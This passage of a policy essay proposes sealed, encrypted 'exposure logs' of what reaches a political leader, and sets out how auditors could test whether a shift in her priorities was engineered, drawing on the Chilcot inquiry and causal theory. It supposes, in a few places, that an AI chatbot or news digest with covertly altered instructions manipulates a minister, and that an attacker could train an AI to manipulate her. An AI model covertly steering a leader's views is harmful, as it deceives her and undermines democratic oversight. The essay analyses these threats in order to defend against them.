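A stolen exposure log would make it easier to manipulate the leader it was supposed to protect. Intelligence services put great effort into learning what persuades foreign leaders, and the log would show them whose memos the minister reads to the end, which kinds of story frighten her, and how she reacts when an aide contradicts her. An attacker could also use the log to train an AI system, by pairing thousands of exposures with what the minister later said and did. The system could then practise on a simulated minister before anyone approached the real one.

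Governments have lost files of comparable sensitivity. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which handled most of the government's background checks, disclosed that hackers had taken records on 21.5 million people. About 19.7 million had applied for a background investigation, and the other 1.8 million were mostly applicants' spouses or partners. The forms asked about debts, drug use, mental health treatment and foreign friends. The hackers also took 5.6 million people's fingerprints. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect. The victims could not change their fingerprints or their past after the theft, and a leader could not easily change what persuades her.

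A Homeland Security official told Congress that encryption would not have prevented this breach, because the intruders had valid login details. Officials needed to consult the files every day, so anyone who could log in as an official could read them. By contrast, nobody needs to read an exposure log in an ordinary month. The office can therefore encrypt each entry with a public key, which locks data but cannot unlock it, and keep the matching private key somewhere else. The computer that writes the log then cannot read old entries, so a hacker who broke into it in July could copy whatever arrived from then on but could not read what the minister had seen in March.

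The office could also reduce the amount of readable material that could be stolen. It could encrypt each month's entries with a separate key and destroy that key after, say, three years, unless an audit was under way. Every copy of those entries would then be unreadable, including stolen ones. A shorter period would be safer, but auditors might miss slow changes in a leader's values.

A sealed log does not protect the original records, since a minister's emails remain on a mail server and her chatbot conversations remain with the chatbot company. It also collects in one place, in date order, what a spy would otherwise have to steal from a dozen systems. For a head of government facing capable foreign intelligence services, this risk may justify logging the formal channels in full and recording only dates and names for the rest.

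### Using the log against a leader

Political opponents can use a log against a leader without hacking it if the law gives them access. Suppose the opposition wins control of the body that runs audits and finds that a minister spent an evening asking a chatbot about crimes by migrants, five days before she proposed moving money from hospitals to the border. If they leaked the conversation, it would look as if a chatbot had written her policy, even though she might have decided weeks earlier after reading a briefing paper.

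The size of the log makes such stories easy to find. At 200 exposures a day, about 6,000 items reach a leader in a month. If one in 200 would look bad in a newspaper, an opponent has 30 to choose from in the month before any announcement. The leader's own side could also be selective, releasing the best-argued paper she read and keeping quiet about the rest. Leaders might respond by refusing to change their minds, or by hiding it when they did, which would undermine the honest learning the safeguard is meant to protect.

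People with access to sensitive files have abused that access for political and personal reasons. About a month before the 1992 US presidential election, State Department officials searched Bill Clinton's passport files after rumours that he had once tried to renounce his citizenship. They found no evidence that he had, and the official who ordered the search lost her job. In 2016 police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor who had forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest.

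Rules can make such abuse harder. The law on Nixon's papers, as the U.S. Supreme Court read it, gave him notice and a chance to object before anyone used the material. A law on exposure logs could also require anyone who publishes an entry to publish the others on the same subject from the same period, and it could make leaking an entry a crime. These rules would not stop a determined leaker, and winning in court a year later would rarely undo the damage to the leader.

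The traditional way to protect confidential deliberations is to delay publishing the records. The convention that wrote the US Constitution met in private in 1787, and its records stayed sealed for more than 30 years. Under the Presidential Records Act, former and sitting presidents can still claim privilege after the first 12 years, with no final deadline (Shaub 2026, *A New Low?*). Delay protects a leader from her current opponents, but an audit can't wait that long. A law could therefore let auditors read relevant entries in confidence within weeks and keep them from the public for decades. The public would then have to trust the auditors, unless it could check their work without reading the log.

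### Checking a secret process

US courts face much the same problem when they authorise surveillance. A judge who lets police obtain a suspect's emails usually seals the order so that the suspect doesn't find out, and may forget to unseal it later. The public can't tell how often this happens or whether the police kept to the order. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that would let outsiders check whether police and companies follow the rules while the orders stay secret.

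The system uses cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. Nobody can see what is inside, and the person who sealed the envelope cannot swap the contents later. An ordinary hash, of the kind used in a hash chain, also guards well against swapping, but it hides short, predictable entries poorly. Someone who suspected that the minister had phoned a particular banker on 3 March could hash the likely wording and check for a match. A commitment mixes a long random number with the entry, so guessing the wording no longer helps.

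When a judge issues an order, she posts a cryptographic commitment to it on a public ledger that nobody can edit, along with the date when the seal expires. An agency that then asks a company for data posts a commitment to its request and a zero-knowledge argument that the request matches a judge's order. A zero-knowledge argument is a mathematical proof that a statement about hidden data is true, and it reveals nothing else about the data. The company posts a similar proof that it handed over only what the order covered. If the agency asks for something no judge approved, it can't produce a valid proof, and anyone reading the ledger can see that.

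A leader's office could adapt this to answer narrow questions about its log. For instance, legislators might ask whether one company's chatbot had drafted more than half of the papers on border policy that a minister received between January and June. The office could answer yes or no and attach a proof that the answer followed from the sealed entries. Legislators would learn about the minister's dependence on that company without reading the papers.

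The courts' system can also use a method called secure multiparty computation to produce totals while keeping the individual figures private. Suppose two ministers had 7 and 4 conversations with Grok last month and want to publish only the sum. Each splits her number into three random-looking parts and sends one to each of three separate servers.

| | Server A | Server B | Server C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
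| First minister's parts | 52 | −31 | −14 | 7 |
| Second minister's parts | −20 | 9 | 15 | 4 |
| Each server's total | 32 | −22 | 1 | 11 |

Each server adds up the parts it receives, and the three totals add up to 11. No server learns either minister's number, although with only two ministers, each minister could work out the other's from the result. Frankle and colleagues would use the 12 regional federal appeals courts as the servers. In their tests, those 12 servers added up figures from 1,000 simulated judges in under 20 seconds. A simpler design, in which all the judges' computers took part equally, needed nearly eight minutes for 300 judges. Counting how many judges had exceeded some threshold took up to tens of minutes, which would be fast enough for a report published twice a year.

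These methods work for questions about names, dates and quantities. To judge whether a chatbot's argument was misleading, somebody has to read the argument. Narrow answers can also add up to a broad disclosure. If the office reports how many foreign calls the minister took from 1 January to 30 March, and later how many from 1 January to 31 March, anyone can subtract to find how many she took on 31 March. Frankle and colleagues warn against publishing totals too often for a similar reason. An office would need a limit on how many questions outsiders could ask, and somebody independent to enforce it.

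Even the existence of an entry can reveal sensitive information. In a town with little crime, news that the local judge had approved surveillance might alert a gang, so the courts' system can let judges post commitments without revealing which judge posted them. A burst of commitments from a leader's office at 3 a.m. would likewise reveal a crisis. The office could avoid this by posting a fixed number every hour, using dummies to make up the number.

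Like a hash chain, the system cannot ensure that the ledger matches what really happened. Frankle and colleagues assume that judges record their orders faithfully, and their system would not catch an agency and a company that agreed to post nothing. Judge Stephen Smith, whose ideas about court secrecy inspired the design, called it a proof of concept in a statement released by MIT's computer science laboratory (MIT CSAIL, 2018).

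### Splitting the key

Auditors will sometimes have to read the entries, so someone has to hold the private key. If the leader holds it, she can refuse to open the log. If a single auditor holds it, a thief or a party official needs to corrupt only one person. Nixon's original agreement with the government required two physical keys to open the storage area, one held by him and one by the Archivist, so either of them could block access.

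A better arrangement is to divide the key among five holders so that any three can open the log. Adi Shamir published a way of doing this in 1979, and the arithmetic is easy to follow. A straight line is fixed by two points, and a parabola by three. Suppose the key is the number 7. The office picks a random parabola whose height is 7 at x = 0, such as y = x² + 2x + 7, and gives each holder one other point on it:

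| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the parabola (y) | 10 | 15 | 22 | 31 | 42 |

Any three holders can work out the parabola and its height at zero, which is the key. For example, the first three heights rise by 5 and then by 7. Each step on this parabola is 2 bigger than the last, so the step up to 10 must be 3, and the key is 10 − 3 = 7. Two holders can draw a parabola through their points for any key, so they learn essentially nothing. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that ensures two holders learn nothing at all.

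The number of holders required is a compromise between theft and deadlock. Suppose that in a given year an attacker has a 5% chance of getting each holder's share, and that each holder has an 80% chance of being available and willing when auditors properly ask. If the holders are independent, the chance that an attacker gets at least three shares is:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12%

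The 10 is the number of ways to choose three holders out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four. Replacing 5% with 80% and 95% with 20% in the same formula gives a 94% chance that auditors can open the log.

| Shares needed | Chance that an attacker can open the log | Chance that auditors can open it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 (Nixon's arrangement) | 0.25% | 64% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 99% |
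| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 94% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 74% |

Requiring three of five shares is safer than requiring two of two, and more likely to work when needed. But stolen shares accumulate. If each share has a 5% chance of being stolen each year and the shares never change, after ten years each has a 40% chance of having been stolen, and the chance that an attacker has at least three is 32%. The holders can reduce this risk by replacing their shares every year with points on a new parabola that has the same height at zero. Old shares then can't be combined with new ones, and the attacker's chance of success over ten years falls to about 1.2%.

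All these figures apply only if each holder's corruption is independent of the others'. Suppose instead that the governing party appoints three of the five holders, and that there is a 5% chance in a given year that its leaders ask for improper access to the log and all three agree. Those three can open the log without the other two, so the risk is 5%, about 43 times the figure for independent holders.

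The same three people could also keep the log shut, because the other two would be one share short. If the three decide as a group and agree to proper requests 80% of the time, auditors can open the log 80% of the time instead of 94%. Even 80% is generous, because a party's appointees would be most likely to refuse when an audit threatened the party, which is when auditors would most need their consent.

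A fairer split would give two shares to appointees of the government, two to appointees of the opposition and one to a judge. Neither party could then open the log or block access to it alone. If each pair always acts together, with the same 5% and 80% probabilities as before, the risk of improper opening is about 0.7% and auditors can gain access 90% of the time. That is worse than with five independent holders, but much better than with one party in control. The holders would also need to avoid less obvious links, such as storing their shares with the same cloud company or asking the same chatbot whether to agree to a request.

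## Running an audit after a shift in priorities

Once the key holders have opened the log, auditors have to work out which exposures, if any, changed the minister's priorities. Nobody appears to have published a procedure for this. The five steps below illustrate one, using methods that philosophers, political scientists and public inquiries already use. The steps are applied to the minister who put hospitals first in January and the border first in June, and all the figures about her are invented.

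### Step 1: Set the trigger in advance

An audit lets outsiders read a minister's papers and conversations, so her opponents would want one after every decision they dislike. To prevent audits on those grounds, the government should define a marked shift in advance and have an independent official check for one every quarter. A shift might count only if the minister has reversed the order of two priorities in her written statements and proposed moving at least 10% of one priority's budget to the other, both of which this minister has done by the end of June.

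Requiring two signs prevents many false alarms. A government that checks 20 ministers four times a year makes 80 checks. If ordinary variation produces each sign in 5% of checks, auditing on one particular sign alone will lead to four unnecessary audits a year. If the signs are independent, both will appear by chance in 0.25% of checks, or about once in five years. The real rate would be between these two, because a minister who talks more about the border is also likely to spend more on it.

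A strict trigger also misses cases. A minister who knows the threshold can stay under it by moving 9% of the budget each year. The trigger would also miss an adviser who only confirms a leader's views, as Grok may have done with Trump. The government could catch some of these cases by also auditing two ministers a year at random. Ministers would then have less reason to see an audit as an accusation, and auditors would learn what an ordinary log looks like, which they need to know in step 5.

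### Step 2: Date the shift

A cause has to come before its effect, so auditors need to know when the minister's priorities changed. The best evidence is what she said and did at the time. Budgets and votes are more reliable than speeches, which speechwriters adapt to the audience. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, advises researchers to begin with good snapshots of a situation at specific moments, before they try to explain how it changed. For the minister, the snapshots might look like this:

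| Date | What she said or did | Her apparent priority |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Tells colleagues that public health has first claim on new money | Hospitals |
| 12 March | Votes for a hospital building programme over new border posts | Hospitals |
| 24 April | Gives a speech that treats the two as equally urgent | Unclear |
| 20 May | Asks officials where hospitals could save money | Unclear |
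| 30 June | Proposes moving funds from hospitals to border posts | Border |

Auditors could defend almost any date between 12 March and 30 June, but the date they chose would determine what they found. If they chose 30 April and looked back 60 days, they would search from 1 March to 29 April, which includes the March briefing paper and the phone call from abroad. If they chose 30 June, they would search from 1 May to 29 June, so they would miss the paper and the call and find the late-night chatbot conversations instead, if they had any record of them.

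When a change is gradual, auditors should treat it as a period that starts with the last clear evidence of the old priority and ends with the first clear evidence of the new one. They should add some weeks at the beginning, because an argument can take time to have an effect. They can then examine each step separately, asking what came before the April speech and what came before the May request.

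The Iraq Inquiry (2016) had to deal with a gradual change of this kind. In 2009 the British government asked a committee chaired by Sir John Chilcot, a retired civil servant, to establish how the country came to join the invasion of Iraq. The inquiry reconstructed what the prime minister, Tony Blair, was hearing as he moved away from containing Saddam Hussein's regime with sanctions and weapons controls.

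| What Blair heard | What he then said or did |
|---|---|
| February 2001: intelligence officials report that sanctions on Iraq are eroding | Suggests to President George W. Bush a better-presented version of containment |
| 28 November 2001: intelligence officials report that Iraq played no part in the 11 September attacks and is unlikely to be working with al-Qaeda | 4 December: sends Bush a strategy for regime change that would build up over time |
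| 26 February 2002: the head of the Secret Intelligence Service reports that the US government thinks containment will not work | Late February: begins to argue publicly that Iraq is a threat that someone must deal with |
| 25 March 2002: the foreign secretary recommends an ultimatum on weapons inspectors | 5–6 April: proposes an ultimatum to Bush at Crawford, Texas |
| July 2002: the head of the Secret Intelligence Service reports that the US has already decided to act | 28 July: writes to Bush, "I will be with you, whatever" |

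The change has no single date. The Iraq Inquiry called the December paper the first step towards a policy of possible intervention, but Blair did not have a ground invasion in mind when he wrote it.

It is also debatable whether this was a shift in priorities. According to the Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, January to April 2002*, Blair feared after 11 September that terrorists might acquire weapons of mass destruction, and became convinced that Iraq had to be dealt with as a priority. He may have raised Iraq's rank among his aims, or he may have kept the same aim, a safe country, and changed his estimate of one danger to it. A trigger based on statements and budgets would start an audit in either case, and the auditors would need the log to tell which had happened.

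### Step 3: List the exposures

If 200 items reach the minister each working day and 25 each weekend day, the average is 150 a day, or 9,000 over 60 days. If 1% of them touch on the border or hospital funding, the auditors have 90 candidates. For a gradual change that took 180 days, they would have 270.

The person who chooses the candidates should not know which sources are under suspicion, because an auditor who suspects the chatbot will tend to notice what it wrote. Software can do the first sorting, but a person should check some of the items it rejects. If one in 500 of the checked items is relevant, the software has probably missed about 18 relevant items among the 8,910 it rejected.

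Many candidates will come shortly before the shift purely by chance. With 90 in 60 days, any week the auditors choose will contain ten or eleven. This is also true of striking items. Suppose that only five of the 90 were alarming enough to change anyone's mind, and that they arrived on random days. The chance that at least one fell in the final week is:

1 − (53/60)⁵ ≈ 0.46, or 46%

So an alarming story in the week before the shift is very weak evidence, although it would make a good headline.

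Blair's case shows how misleading timing can be. Six days before he sent Bush a strategy for regime change, he had an assessment that Iraq was probably not helping al-Qaeda. That assessment gave him no reason to act against Iraq, so an auditor would need to look at other possible influences, such as his conversation with Bush the day before he sent the strategy.

One well-known document can also draw attention away from the rest. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, public argument focused on a secret intelligence summary, the President's Daily Brief of 6 August. The National Security Archive (2004), citing the CIA and the commission that investigated the attacks, pointed out that earlier and later briefs had mentioned al-Qaeda or Bin Laden 40 other times.

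Auditors can reduce the problem by comparing the 60 days with an earlier period. If the minister received 90 relevant items in the 60 days and 85 in the 60 days before that, her exposure barely changed. A rise from 30 to 90 would deserve more attention, but it could be a result of the shift, since a minister who has become interested in the border will ask for papers about it. The auditors should therefore mark which items she asked for and which arrived unprompted, and concentrate on those that arrived before her first request.

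### Step 4: Test the candidates

The experiments on persuasion showed that talking to an AI system can change people's opinions, but the auditors have to find out whether one exposure changed this minister's priorities. Philosophers call the first kind of claim type causality and the second actual causality. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) illustrates type causality with "smoking causes lung cancer" and actual causality with the claim that David's 30 years of heavy smoking gave him cancer last year.

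Lawyers usually test actual causality with a counterfactual question, asking whether the result would have happened without the supposed cause. The test fails when a second cause would have produced the same result. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Suzy's throw clearly broke the bottle, but it doesn't count as a cause under the test because the bottle would have broken anyway.

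The minister's shift could have the same structure. Suppose the March paper convinced her, but the chatbot would have convinced her in May if the paper had never arrived. She would have changed her priorities by June either way, so under the but-for test the paper was not a cause.

Halpern and Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, developed a way round this. They describe a situation with variables, each worth 1 if something happened and 0 if it did not in simple cases like this one, and write an equation for how each depends on the others. For the minister:

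- *paper convinces* = 1 if *paper arrives* = 1
- *chatbot convinces* = 1 if *chatbot argues* = 1 and *paper convinces* = 0
- *shift* = 1 if *paper convinces* = 1 or *chatbot convinces* = 1

In Halpern's 2015 version, an auditor imagines that the supposed cause was absent, while holding chosen facts at their actual values. The paper and the chatbot's argument both reached the minister, but the chatbot did not convince her because the paper already had. If the auditor holds *chatbot convinces* at 0 and removes the paper, *paper convinces* and *shift* both fall to 0, so the paper was a cause. If the auditor removes the chatbot's argument instead, *paper convinces* is still 1 and the shift still happens, whatever else the auditor holds fixed, so the chatbot was not a cause. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) also prefers this version because it is the simplest to state and the easiest to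 work with.

The equations show the auditors that they need to know whether the paper really had convinced the minister by May. The equations don't establish this, so the auditors would have to look for evidence in what she wrote and said in March and April.

Exposures can also work together. Halpern describes a forest fire that starts after an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes a tree. If the fire needed both, each was a cause. If either would have been enough, the two together were the cause and each was part of it. The March paper may have given the minister figures while the chatbot alarmed her, and she may have needed both. In that case, auditors who looked for a single cause would get the answer wrong.

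Two careful teams could still reach different verdicts. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl say their definition supports a causal claim only relative to a particular model. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) accepts that this makes judgements of actual causation subjective, because someone must choose the variables. In the version of the fire where either cause was enough, Halpern shows that adding variables for how the fire started turns the lightning from part of a cause into a cause. Similarly, one team might ask only whether the minister's priorities shifted, while another asks whether they shifted through evidence or fear. Each team should write down its variables before weighing the evidence, so that others can challenge the choice.

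Political scientists have a more practical method, called process tracing, for events that happen only once, such as a particular war. They look for evidence that helps distinguish one explanation from another. Collier describes four kinds of test and illustrates them with "Silver Blaze", a story in which Sherlock Holmes investigates the death of a racehorse's trainer, John Straker.

A straw-in-the-wind test makes an explanation only slightly more or less likely. A dog's silence on the night of the crime suggests that it knew the intruder, but does not prove it. An explanation must pass a hoop test to remain possible. Simpson carried a possible murder weapon, so he remains a suspect, though many innocent people would also pass this test. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, but failing does not rule it out. Somebody drugged the stable boy's curried mutton, and a maid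 had brought it from Straker's house, so the plan to drug him must have begun there. A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest. Such tests are rare, but several weaker tests together can sometimes achieve the same result.

The auditors could apply the tests to the claim that the March paper caused the minister's shift:

| Test | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
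| Straw in the wind | Did she mention crossings more often after March? | Slightly more likely | Slightly less likely |
| Hoop | Did the paper's contents reach her before her priorities began to move? | Still possible | Ruled out as the start of the shift |
| Smoking gun | Did she write beside the figures that the border must now come before hospitals? | Much more likely | Little changed, since she may not write such notes |
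| Doubly decisive | Did she write that note before any other candidate had reached her? | Close to proven, and the others ruled out as the start | The other candidates remain |

Which test a piece of evidence belongs to depends on what the auditors already know. Simpson's timidity eliminates him only if timid people never commit savage murders. The minister's note is a smoking gun only if she rarely writes such things. If she writes "this must come first" on half the papers she reads, the note is a straw in the wind. A good log lets the auditors check how often she writes it.

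The auditors should use the same questions to test explanations that involve no AI system and no adviser. For example, the minister may have changed her priorities to please her party before an election, or because she visited a border town. If the auditors test only the chatbot, the digest and the aide, they are likely to conclude that one of those three was responsible.

### More evidence: reruns, comparisons and drafts

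Auditors can't run the minister's six months again, but they can run her AI systems again. This could help them find out why the hospital stories in her daily digest fell from 20 in January to one in March. Suppose that the operator changed the digest's instructions in February and the AI model in the same month. The auditors could give the system March's articles under each combination and count the hospital stories it chose:

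| | January's model | March's model |
|---|---|---|
| January's instructions | 20 | 19 |
| March's instructions | 2 | 1 |

These results would show that the new instructions removed the hospital stories and that the new model made almost no difference. The auditors could then ask who wrote the instructions and why.

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so auditors have to compare many answers. Suppose a chatbot mentions crime in one answer out of ten under the old instructions and in four out of ten under the new ones. Even if the change in instructions had no effect, one or none of the five mentions would fall in the old group about 15% of the time. If the auditors found the same proportions in 100 answers under each set of instructions, they could safely rule out chance.

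Rerunning tests on a model becomes difficult if the company withdraws it. A leader's office could prepare for this by putting a fixed set of questions to all its AI systems every month and keeping the answers, which would show how a system behaved even after it was withdrawn. Mushkani similarly proposes rerunning a system's tests on each new release, to catch changes that undo earlier commitments.

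Auditors can rerun the system to see how it behaves, but that won't tell them how the minister would have reacted to a different digest. She may have skipped the hospital stories even in January. Showing her the alternative digest in July would not help, because she would read it with her new priorities. Auditors could train an AI model on her past speeches and test that instead, but they would have no way to check whether she would have reacted as the model did.

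Auditors can gather evidence about people by comparing officials who used a system with officials who did not. Suppose 40 officials received the digest, 40 did not, and nobody moved from the border to hospitals.

| | Put the border first in January | Put the border first in June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the digest | 8 (20%) | 18 (45%) | +25 points |
| Did not | 8 (20%) | 14 (35%) | +15 points |

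Events that affected everyone, such as the rise in crossings, could account for the 15-point change among those who did not receive the digest. The remaining 10 points may be due to the digest, but they represent only four people, so they could also be chance. The groups may also have differed from the start, since officials who were becoming interested in the border might have been more likely to sign up. The office could prevent this by giving the digest to departments in random order. Officials also talk to each other, so the digest may have influenced some who never received it, which would make its effect look smaller than it was.

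Even a reliable result from thousands of officials would establish only type causality. If 25 of every 100 recipients shifted, and 15 of them would have shifted anyway, the digest made the difference for 10 of the 25. Without knowing anything else about the minister, the auditors could say there was a 40% chance that she was one of the 10. The comparison would be less useful for the chatbot on her phone, which was responding to her questions and may not have treated anyone else the same way.

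Early drafts are strong evidence of where the minister's words came from, but much weaker evidence of what changed her mind. Suppose her April speech contains the phrase "no care without control". The auditors search the log and find it in a chatbot's answer to her aide on 3 March, then in the aide's memo of 9 March. The foreign minister who rang in April therefore did not introduce the phrase to her office. But the aide and the chatbot may both have taken it from a newspaper, and one chatbot may give the same phrase to dozens of people. The minister may also have changed her mind first and then looked for a good line.

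The Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2016) used documents in a similar way. It traced how intelligence assessments changed between 2000 and March 2003, how strong their evidence was, and how ministers used them in policy and in public.

Blair's position was harder to trace through the documents. At Crawford in April 2002 he told Bush what he thought a successful policy on Iraq would need. Documents from the next few months together listed nine such points, including international support and progress in the Middle East peace process. By 19 July, a Cabinet Office paper described three conditions for British support. Blair thought he had been trying to influence American policy, while senior ministers and advisers thought he had set conditions for taking part in the war. An auditor who found only the July paper would have had a clear but possibly mistaken account of what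 Blair meant in April.

### Step 5: State how confident the audit is

Finally, the auditors have to say how likely it is that somebody deliberately engineered the shift in the minister's priorities. This depends on the evidence in her case and on the base rate, which is how common engineered shifts are.

Suppose that 2% of shifts are engineered. The auditors look for a warning sign, such as an unexplained change to an AI system's instructions shortly before the shift, which appears in 70% of engineered shifts and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 shifts:

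| | With the sign | Without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Not engineered | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 112 | 888 | 1,000 |

The minister's shift is one of the 112 with the sign, and 14 of those (12.5%) are engineered. Auditors who treated the sign as proof would be wrong seven times out of eight. The sign still raises the probability from 2% to 12.5%, which is enough to justify more investigation but not an accusation.

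If the signs were independent, a second sign with the same error rates would raise the probability to 50%, and a third would raise it to 87.5%. Often they would not be independent. For example, the changed instructions caused the hospital stories to go missing, so those two signs together count for little more than one.

The process-tracing tests draw informally on the same logic (*Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*, 2014). A smoking gun is a sign that hardly ever appears in innocent cases. If this sign appeared in 0.1% of shifts that nobody engineered, instead of 10%, the probability that someone engineered the shift would be 93%.

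All these figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the real base rate. With the original sign, a base rate of 0.2% gives a probability of 1.4%, and a base rate of 10% gives 44%. Random audits would help show how often the sign appears in ordinary cases, but they would reveal the base rate only if auditors could already recognise an engineered shift. The audit report should therefore give a range and state the assumptions behind each end.

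The auditors should also define their warning signs before they open the log. If each of the 90 candidates has a 1% chance of looking suspicious for innocent reasons, there is a 60% chance that at least one will. An auditor who reads all 90 before deciding what counts as suspicious will usually find something.

Auditors should report separately how likely it is that an exposure contributed to the shift and that somebody engineered it. They might be 80% confident that the March paper contributed, but only 10% to 20% confident that anybody engineered the shift. Whether an influence was improper is a further question, since the paper could have been honest.

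### The time and access a real inquiry needed

The Iraq Inquiry shows how slow this work can be without an exposure log. When Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced it in June 2009, he expected it to take a year. It took seven and cost £13,126,900, according to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Lessons still to be learned from the Chilcot Inquiry* (2017). The committee concluded that the delay had undermined the public confidence the inquiry was supposed to restore.

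Part of the reason was its scope. The inquiry covered nine years, heard more than 150 witnesses and received more than 150,000 government documents. In the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2015), Chilcot told MPs that each question led to others, and that they could have a full account or a tight deadline but not both. An audit of one minister over six months would be much smaller, and with a log the auditors would avoid most of the search for documents.

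Auditors would have to judge how far to trust the documents. The Iraq Inquiry compared witnesses' memories with records from the time, which it considered the most reliable source. But it warned that minutes leave things out and tend to under-represent dissent, so it also checked the Cabinet's formal minutes against officials' notebooks. The inquiry had no records to check for some conversations. According to *Chilcot Iraq War Report Extracts* (2016), Blair made most pre-war decisions about Iraq in small meetings, and officials minuted only some of those meetings.

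The inquiry also had to consider what Blair had not heard. Daniel Thornton of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, highlights the inquiry's finding that the Joint Intelligence Committee should have told Blair plainly that the intelligence did not establish beyond doubt that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons.

The most serious dispute was over Blair's notes to Bush and records of their conversations. The inquiry could read them but needed the government's agreement to publish any of their contents. The head of the civil service at first refused to release the notes, because of a strong convention that such exchanges stay secret permanently. Chilcot's committee replied that retired politicians had already given one-sided accounts of many of the same events in their memoirs. The two sides took about 13 months, until September 2014, to agree on what the inquiry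 could use, and the inquiry eventually published 29 of the 30 notes it referred to. Chilcot did not accuse the government of obstruction, but he had been unwilling to send people his draft criticisms of them until he knew which evidence he could show them.

Giving those people a chance to reply took more time, but it also produced relevant documents that the inquiry had not seen. The minister's aide and the company that runs her chatbot should have the same chance, and the auditors should allow time for it. The inquiry had no access to American archives, so it could learn what Blair wrote to Bush but not what Bush's advisers told him about it. The minister's auditors would have the same difficulty with the foreign minister who rang her in April.

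The commission on the 11 September attacks accepted limited access to the President's Daily Briefs to finish on time. It wanted to know what information about the threat Bill Clinton and George W. Bush had received in them. In *9/11 Panel*, the commission's leaders, Kean and Hamilton (2003), defended a deal under which two representatives would check the relevant items and a team of four would examine the most important ones. They could have tried to force the White House to hand over the briefs, but they expected a court fight that might outlast the commission and leave it with nothing.

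They said nobody was editing the relevant articles. However, The Nation's *Condi's Cover-up Caves In* reports that the White House vetted the notes of the commission's two readers before the readers reported to their colleagues. Victims' families objected that the full commission should see the briefs. A law on exposure logs could avoid some of these arguments by settling before any audit who may read the entries, who may take notes and who may check the notes.

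The commission reviewed every brief from the three years before the attacks that mentioned al-Qaeda, Bin Laden or Afghanistan, and condensed them into a 7,000-word summary. It finished in 2004, but the public still can't check this part of its work. According to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026), officials were still reviewing the summary for release in February 2026, about five years after President Biden directed them to publish it.

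## Deciding whether the influence was manipulation

Suppose the auditors conclude that the chatbot on the minister's phone did most to change her priorities, and she has handed over the conversations. They still don't know whether anybody wronged her, since a good argument would also have changed her mind. They need a standard for telling manipulation from good argument. Philosophers disagree about whether that standard should depend on how a person came to hold a value, or only on what the person is like now.

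### Why a value's history might matter

In 1991 the philosopher John Christman proposed that a desire is a person's own if she accepts, or would accept, the way it developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions. First, the person did not resist the process while attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Second, her lack of resistance does not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

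The first condition covers changes that nobody noticed at the time. If the minister would have cancelled her news digest on learning that someone had told it to drop hospital stories, the desire it produced fails the test. For the second condition, auditors would want to know whether she was exhausted when she talked to the chatbot. The times in a log would help them judge this.

The main argument for looking at history compares two people with the same values. McKenna (2012), in *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History*, recounts Alfred Mele's best-known example. Ann is a philosopher who happily works twelve hours a day, seven days a week. Her colleague Beth has decided, after years of careful thought, that other things matter more. Their dean can't persuade Beth to work like Ann, so he secretly hires brainwashers, who replace her values with Ann's. Beth is surprised by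 her new zest for philosophy and supposes that she has grown tired of her previous life. When she reflects on her new values, she fully approves of them. The argument then runs:

1. Ann and Beth now have the same relevant values, and each approves of them on reflection.
2. Ann's values are her own in a way that Beth's are not.
3. Their present states of mind therefore cannot account for the difference.
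4. What does differ is how they came by their values, so history matters.

If this is right, auditors could not determine whether the minister was manipulated by examining her as she is in July, however thoroughly. They would need a record of how she changed.

It is harder to say which histories are bad. In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) proposes that a person is not responsible for an action if three things are true. First, for years her values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing, and she was responsible for having those values. Second, very recent manipulation, to which she did not consent, suddenly and radically transformed them. Third, her new values leave her unable to act otherwise, or able to do so only because of other values the manipulators implanted. The minister's case is much milder. She changed over six months, and her old values never ruled out spending money on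 the border. But Mele's condition describes only one way to lose responsibility, so failing to meet it doesn't show that her change was legitimate.

Under an earlier version of Mele's theory, the test is whether a value arose in a way that bypassed the person's ability to control her own mental life. Brainwashing bypasses that ability, but a digest that leaves out hospitals may not, because the minister may have reasoned perfectly well from one-sided evidence. Auditors will probably meet many more cases like the minister's than like Beth's.

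A good origin may not be enough either. *Beyond History* (Weimer, 2009) discusses another of Mele's characters, Alice, an addiction specialist who deliberately makes herself a heroin addict for research. She later decides to stop and can't. She chose to create the desire but no longer controls it. The auditors should therefore also read entries from after the shift. If the digest never again showed the minister evidence about hospitals, she had little chance to reconsider.

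Philosophers who think history matters also disagree about what it has to contain. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza require a positive history, in which the person came to see herself as responsible for what she does, based on suitable evidence. Mele requires only the absence of a bad history. This disagreement affects how an audit should treat gaps in the log. If the minister had to show that a good process produced her priorities, every missing entry would count against her. It is fairer to let her change in priorities stand unless auditors find evidence that a bad process produced it, because nobody could document where all their values came from.

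### The view that only the present counts

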